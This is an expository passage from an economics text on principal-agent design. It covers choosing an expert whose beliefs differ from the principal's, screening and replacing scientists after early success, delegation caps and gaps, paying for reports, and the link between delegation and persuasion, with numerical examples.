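The manager doesn't always do best with a scientist who shares her beliefs when he has to find something out first. Suppose she puts a weight of 0.7 on the high model and wants as many successes as possible. Before choosing a project, the scientist can run a check to learn which model is true. The effort of checking is as bad for him as losing 0.14 successes, and she bears none of it.

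A scientist who shares the manager's weight of 0.7 would try the new project without checking. The check would raise the chance of success by 0.4 if the low model is true, and he gives that model a 30% chance, so the check is worth only 0.12 to him. It is worth 0.16 to a scientist with a weight of 0.6, so he runs it. By the manager's beliefs, running the check raises the chance of success from 0.59 to 0.71. Anyone with a weight between 0.47 and 0.65 would run it, and it is worth most to someone with a weight of 4/7, who considers the two projects equally good.

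*Optimally Biased Expertise* (Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues, 2022) lets the agent choose how to investigate as well as whether to. In its example, a president appoints a minister to choose between two policies, L and R. A right choice is worth 1 to each of them. The minister can run any investigation, at a cost proportional to the expected fall in his uncertainty, measured by entropy. The table applies the paper's formulas to a president who thinks R is right with probability 0.7. The cost is low enough that any minister who investigates ends up 80% sure of the policy he picks.

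| Minister's initial probability that R is right | Picks R when R is right | Picks L when L is right | Right choices the president expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 27% | 98% | 48% |
| 0.50 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.60 | 89% | 67% | 82% |
| 0.70 | 95% | 44% | 80% |
| 0.90 | 100% | 0% | 70% |

A minister who shares the president's prior of 0.7 on R needs little evidence to become 80% sure of R, so he often misses the cases where L is right. A neutral minister checks both policies evenly, but a president who leans towards R thinks he rejects R too often. Ilinov and colleagues prove that the best minister is in between, with odds on R equal to the square root of hers. Her odds are 7/3, so his should be about 1.53, which is a probability of 0.60. This answer doesn't depend on how hard information is to acquire, and with more than two policies the same rule holds for every pair.

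The gain here is only two percentage points. A minister who starts at 0.25 causes a much larger loss, since the president could be right 70% of the time by choosing R without asking anyone.

She could get the same choices from a minister who shares her beliefs but has a slight taste for L, or from one she pays for choosing it. In this example the payment would have to be worth 0.18 per choice of L. She would expect to pay 0.05 for an improvement of 0.02, whereas a difference of opinion costs her nothing. Nor does she need to hand over the decision. If the minister who starts at 0.60 recommends L, she puts a probability of 72% on L being right, so she follows his advice. (There is also an equilibrium in which she ignores him and he therefore doesn't investigate.)

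The equivalence between beliefs, tastes and payments assumes that the agent sees every choice as either right or wrong. When some mistakes are worse than others, choosing an agent for his tastes can work better than choosing him for his beliefs. The principal must also be able to observe candidates' beliefs, perhaps from the positions they have taken in public.

### When agreement is worth more

The economist Eric Van den Steen gives a reason to prefer an agent who agrees with the principal. In a 2005 passage that Mudekereza quotes, he says employees work harder when they agree with a manager's strong beliefs than when they disagree, because she approves their projects more readily and their effort is more likely to pay off. Mudekereza also cites Van den Steen's 2010 work for the view that shared beliefs in firms come mostly from screening at hiring.

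The two arguments concern different kinds of effort. The minister works to find out which policy is right, and he has the authority to act on what he finds. Van den Steen's employee puts effort into a project that needs the manager's approval.

In the running example, the manager wants a scientist with a weight of about 0.6 to check the idea in a pilot study. But if she has already decided on the new project and pays a success bonus, that scientist needs a bonus worth 50 times the extra effort, because he thinks the project is only two percentage points more likely to succeed than routine work. With a weight of 0.7, he would need a bonus worth 11 times the effort, and with 0.9, about four times. So for the project itself, she might want a scientist who is more confident in the idea than the one who runs the pilot study.

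The need for approval can also increase effort. Ilinov and colleagues describe a model by Che and Kartik (2009) in which an adviser who disagrees with the principal investigates more to persuade her. They suspect that an adviser who could choose what to study would gather different evidence rather than more of it.

### Sorting scientists by how easily they lose trust

Candidates may also differ in γ, the constant that converts unexplained evidence into doubt. With an effort cost of 0.5, as before, no pay scheme can get a scientist to continue after a success if his γ is below 0.149. The manager can't see γ, so Mudekereza proposes that she offer two contracts at hiring and let each scientist choose. One is for routine work and the other is for innovation. After an early success, the innovation contract's pay depends on whether the next attempt also succeeds.

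Suppose second-period pay is a bonus of 3 for another success. After a first success, a scientist with a γ of 0.1 would do routine work to earn the bonus, and values it at 0.31. With a γ of 0.3, he would continue with the new project and value the bonus at 1.01 after subtracting the extra effort. With a γ of 1, the bonus is worth 1.50 to him. The innovation contract therefore becomes more attractive relative to the routine one as γ rises. If some candidates prefer each contract, a single cutoff in γ separates the two groups.

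Mudekereza assumes that everyone who takes the innovation contract starts on the new project. The manager would have to ensure this through pay, because she can't see what the scientist works on. The result also doesn't guarantee a cutoff above 0.149, so a scientist who chooses innovation may still stop after a success. The manager can raise the cutoff by offering more fixed pay for routine work.

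A scientist with a large γ is also slow to notice that the roadmap is wrong. If his γ is 0.4, he avoids the trap after an early success, but if the new project really succeeds only 45% of the time, his doubts would never limit the time he spends on it.

### Replacing the scientist after a success

If the manager can't screen, Mudekereza suggests replacing the scientist after a success. The newcomer hears about the success and accepts the weight of 0.89 on the high model, but his doubt stays at its starting level. If that level is 1, pay can give the new project an advantage of up to 0.75 for him, compared with 0.34 for the original scientist. The effort cost of 0.5 lies between the two, so only the newcomer will continue. Replacing the scientist costs the manager something, but her profit now rises with the value of scaling up the project, so she should replace him if that value is high enough.

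It isn't clear why the newcomer would be less worried. He has the same roadmap and knows the same result, so if he applied the same rule, he would arrive at the same doubt of 2.23. The remedy works only if doubt comes from living through the surprise, or if the manager leaves out whatever made the success surprising. The first scientist must also be willing to start, knowing that he will lose the project if he succeeds. Mudekereza assumes that he is willing.

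Mudekereza cites two studies of company founders as evidence that firms do replace people after successes. *Founder-CEO Succession and the Paradox of Entrepreneurial Success* (Wasserman, 2003) followed 202 internet start-ups. Founders became much more likely to lose the job of chief executive when the company finished developing its product, and again with each round of outside financing.

Ewens and Marx (2017), in *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, summarise a larger study published in a journal the following year. Of the 11,929 venture-backed companies in their data, about 15% replaced at least one founder, and these companies were less likely to go public or be sold. But investors may replace founders because a company is in trouble, so Ewens and Marx estimated the effect of replacement from changes in 14 states' enforcement of non-compete agreements, which affect how easily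 a company can recruit an outside executive. By this estimate, replacement made a good listing or sale more likely. It appeared to help more when the founder left the company altogether.

Neither study measured anyone's trust in a model, and simpler explanations fit the findings at least as well. Running a large company takes different skills from starting one, and Ewens and Marx credit the more experienced executives who take over. But in Mudekereza's account, the newcomer is no more skilled than the person he replaces.

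Investors also gain power as a company grows. Wasserman (2015), in *The throne vs. the kingdom*, describes a dilemma in which founders give up control to attract the money and people they need. According to *Prominent Investor Influence on Startup*, replacement becomes more common when prominent investors arrive, and the new chief executives are overwhelmingly outsiders who have already run another investor-backed start-up. Investors' growing power would explain why financing rounds predict replacement even if no founder has lost faith.

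Eckhardt, Junkunc and Li (2018) provide a partial test in *Technical Specialized Knowledge and Founder Leadership at Initial Public Offering*, which covers nearly all companies that went public between 1992 and 2002. Companies with more financing rounds had fewer founders in executive posts, but the study found no such pattern for sales growth, a more usual measure of success. Founders were also more likely to remain chief executive where the business depended on specialised technical knowledge. One would expect more replacement in those companies if unexplained breakthroughs drove it.

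Replacing the agent doesn't always help, either. Wang (2019), in *Young Firm Manager Turnover and Performance*, finds that young British firms did worse after senior managers left. Those managers left after their outside opportunities changed, so the finding is more relevant to losing someone valuable than to an investor choosing to replace him. Better evidence for Mudekereza's remedy would show that people become less willing to continue after surprising successes than after expected ones, and that their successors don't.

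### How much to let him decide

A delegation set is economists' term for the list of decisions an agent may choose from. Suppose the right amount to spend on a project is θ million dollars, where θ is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The scientist knows θ but wants to spend θ + 0.1 million. The manager doesn't know θ and wants him to spend exactly θ million. Each loses the square of the difference between the amount spent, in millions, and their own target.

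Her best policy is to let him spend any amount up to 0.9. He then spends the full 0.9 whenever θ is above 0.8. In those cases θ averages 0.9, so the cap is what she would choose if she knew only that θ was above 0.8. A lower cap would prevent more overspending but would also leave less for the projects that need the most money.

Suppose instead that the scientist doesn't know θ at first, and his effort determines the chance that he finds out. If he learns nothing, he spends 0.6. The manager can make learning nothing worse for him by banning amounts between 0.5 and 0.7. He must then choose 0.5 or 0.7 if he learns nothing. These are equally bad for him, so suppose he chooses 0.5, which she prefers.

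The ban raises the agent's value of learning θ from 0.081 to 0.090, so he tries harder to learn it. The manager is slightly worse off under the ban when he learns that θ is near the middle of the range. But even if his effort didn't change, she would gain from the ban unless he learned θ more than 94% of the time.

*Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) proves that when the agent's bias is small, the best delegation set has a cap and a gap around the decision he would make without information. If his bias is large and his effort levels off quickly enough as learning becomes more valuable to him, a cap alone is best. When learning takes a great deal of effort, the principal may even allow one amount that both of them consider too high whatever θ is. He would choose it only after learning that θ is very high, when the cap would otherwise constrain him most, so it gives him another reason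 to investigate.

A gap can also encourage an unbiased scientist to learn, as Dezső Szalay showed in 2005. But without information he would spend 0.5, which is already what the manager wants, so the gap pushes him away from her preferred amount, whereas it pushes a slightly biased scientist towards it. Ball and Gao find that, for a range of learning costs, the manager therefore prefers a slightly biased agent to an unbiased one. In the minister example, by contrast, banning a policy never helps, because either policy may be right and the other is no substitute.

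The principal may not know which values of θ are likely. In *Delegation without Priors* (2026), the principal's best rule is to draw the delegation set at random. Each set lets the agent keep a default decision or choose from a higher range, separated from the default by a gap. The set therefore determines how strong the agent's case for change must be and how much freedom he has once he leaves the default.

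Timing also matters if the agent learns gradually. *Delegating learning* (Escobar and Zhang, 2021) studies an agent who privately watches for news that would settle whether an investment is good. Suppose good investments produce news after a year on average, bad ones produce none, and both parties discount the future by 10% a year. If the agent would gain 20 times as much from a good investment as he would lose from a bad one, he wants to invest at once when the probability of success is above 35%. If the principal would gain only five times as much as she would lose, she wants to wait for good news unless the probability is above 69%. At a probability of 50%, he therefore wants to invest at once and she wants to wait.

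If she invested as soon as he reported good news, he would report it immediately, whether or not he had any. She therefore has to delay after a report, and shorten the delay as time passes. In Escobar and Zhang's illustration, a report today leads to investment in five days, and a report tomorrow leads to investment four and a half days after that. Waiting one more day for real news then costs the agent only half a day. (With the numbers above, he would want to wait of his own accord after about seven months without news.)

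To keep the agent learning for longer, the principal has to make all the earlier delays longer, so she acts on good news more slowly. She may do better to set a deadline and invest at that point if he has reported no bad news. Escobar and Zhang suggest that a drug regulator, which has a lot to lose from approving a harmful drug, should have a long review. A board that relies on a manager to judge an acquisition should set a short deadline if his career concerns are strong and he would gain much more from a good deal than lose from a bad one.

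### Paying for a report

If the manager can pay the scientist for his findings, she can also control how much he learns. Suppose he starts with a weight of 0.5 on the high model and can choose any investigation, at a cost of κ per unit of expected reduction in the entropy of his beliefs. She will eventually know which model is true, so she can pay him for naming the right one and nothing for naming the wrong one. If she offers 1.39κ, he investigates until he is 80% sure. If she offers 2.20κ, he continues until he is 90% sure.

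Whitmeyer and Zhang (2022), in *Buying Opinions*, prove that such contracts can get the agent to carry out any investigation he is able to run and report honestly, even though the principal sees neither the investigation nor what he found. Pay only has to depend on both the report and the truth. Only the difference in pay between reports affects what he learns, so she can replace the bonus of 1.39κ with a payment of 0.47κ for a right answer and a fine of 0.92κ for a wrong one. Her expected payment is then 0.19κ, which exactly covers the cost of his investigation. If she can't fine him, she expects to pay 1.11κ, nearly six times as much. A risk-averse scientist would need extra pay for the risk.

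Xia (2025), in *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States*, considers a firm that has to pay a consultant based on early signs, such as first sales, because the truth about a new project may take years to emerge. If the early signs can distinguish every possible state on average, the firm can still induce any investigation, however noisy the signs are, but noise makes this more expensive. If an indicator is right 70% of the time, the firm has to pay 3.47κ whenever the consultant's report agrees with it, and expects to pay 2.15κ. If the indicator is right 55% of the time, the firm expects to pay about 7.3κ.

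Blackwell's ranking doesn't settle which indicator is cheaper. Xia compares the 70% indicator with one that gives a good reading 50% of the time under the high model and 20% of the time under the low model. Neither is a garbling of the other, yet the 70% indicator is cheaper whatever the firm wants the consultant to learn. In the running example, the other indicator would cost the manager 2.52κ.

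Some employers instead pay according to their own later decision. Baseball scouts receive a bonus if a player they recommended makes the team, and headhunters earn a fee if the client hires their candidate. Whitmeyer and Zhang point out that employers may then be unable to induce some investigations, and may make worse decisions because those decisions now determine what they pay.

### Turning a delegation problem into a persuasion problem

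A principal can limit what an agent may do or limit what he knows. Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk (2019), in *Persuasion Meets Delegation*, prove that under general conditions a solution to one of these problems also solves a version of the other.

Each problem comes down to choosing a set of numbers. In delegation, they are the decisions the agent may take. In persuasion, they are cutoffs, and the agent learns only which cutoffs the state lies between. Where the set includes a whole interval, he learns the state exactly. (This excludes signals that group high and low states together but separate the ones in between.)

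To translate a delegation problem into a persuasion problem, let f(θ, x) be a player's gain from a slightly higher decision x when the state is θ. In the matching persuasion problem, that gain is −f(x, θ), with the state and the decision swapped and the sign reversed. Any set of numbers then gives the principal the same expected payoff in both problems, apart from a change of scale.

In the spending example, the scientist's gain is θ + 0.1 − x, up to a constant factor. After the swap it becomes θ − 0.1 − x, so he wants x to be 0.1 below the state, θ. The manager's gain is still θ − x.

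| | Delegation | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| State | The right amount to spend, from 0 to 1 | The merit of a project, from 0 to 1.5 |
| Scientist's decision | How much to spend, from 0 to 1.5 | What share of his time to give it, from 0 to 1 |
| What he knows | The state | What the manager's test tells him |
| What he wants | The state plus 0.1 | The expected state minus 0.1 |
| What she wants | The state | The state |
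| Her best policy | Allow any amount up to 0.9 | Report the exact merit up to 0.9, and above that only that it exceeds 0.9 |

One can check the persuasion answer directly. If the scientist hears only that the merit exceeds 0.9, he expects it to be 1.2 and gives the project all his time. If he knew the merit was exactly 0.9, he would give it 0.8 of his time. At that merit the manager wants him to give 0.9, so both choices miss by 0.1 and she is indifferent between them. She prefers the vague report when the merit is above 0.9 and the exact one when it is below.

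The swap is needed because the two tools have different effects when the payoffs stay the same. Suppose an agent wants to match a state that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If he learns only whether it is above or below 1/3, he chooses 1/6 or 2/3. If he instead knows the state but may choose only 1/6 or 2/3, he switches between them at their midpoint, 5/12.

Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk use the translation to study how to regulate a monopolist that privately knows its costs. With linear demand and a single-peaked distribution of costs, known results about persuasion imply that the regulator should let the firm choose any price up to a cap. The cap should be higher if the firm can shut down, because a shutdown would eliminate both the firm's profit and its customers' gains from buying.
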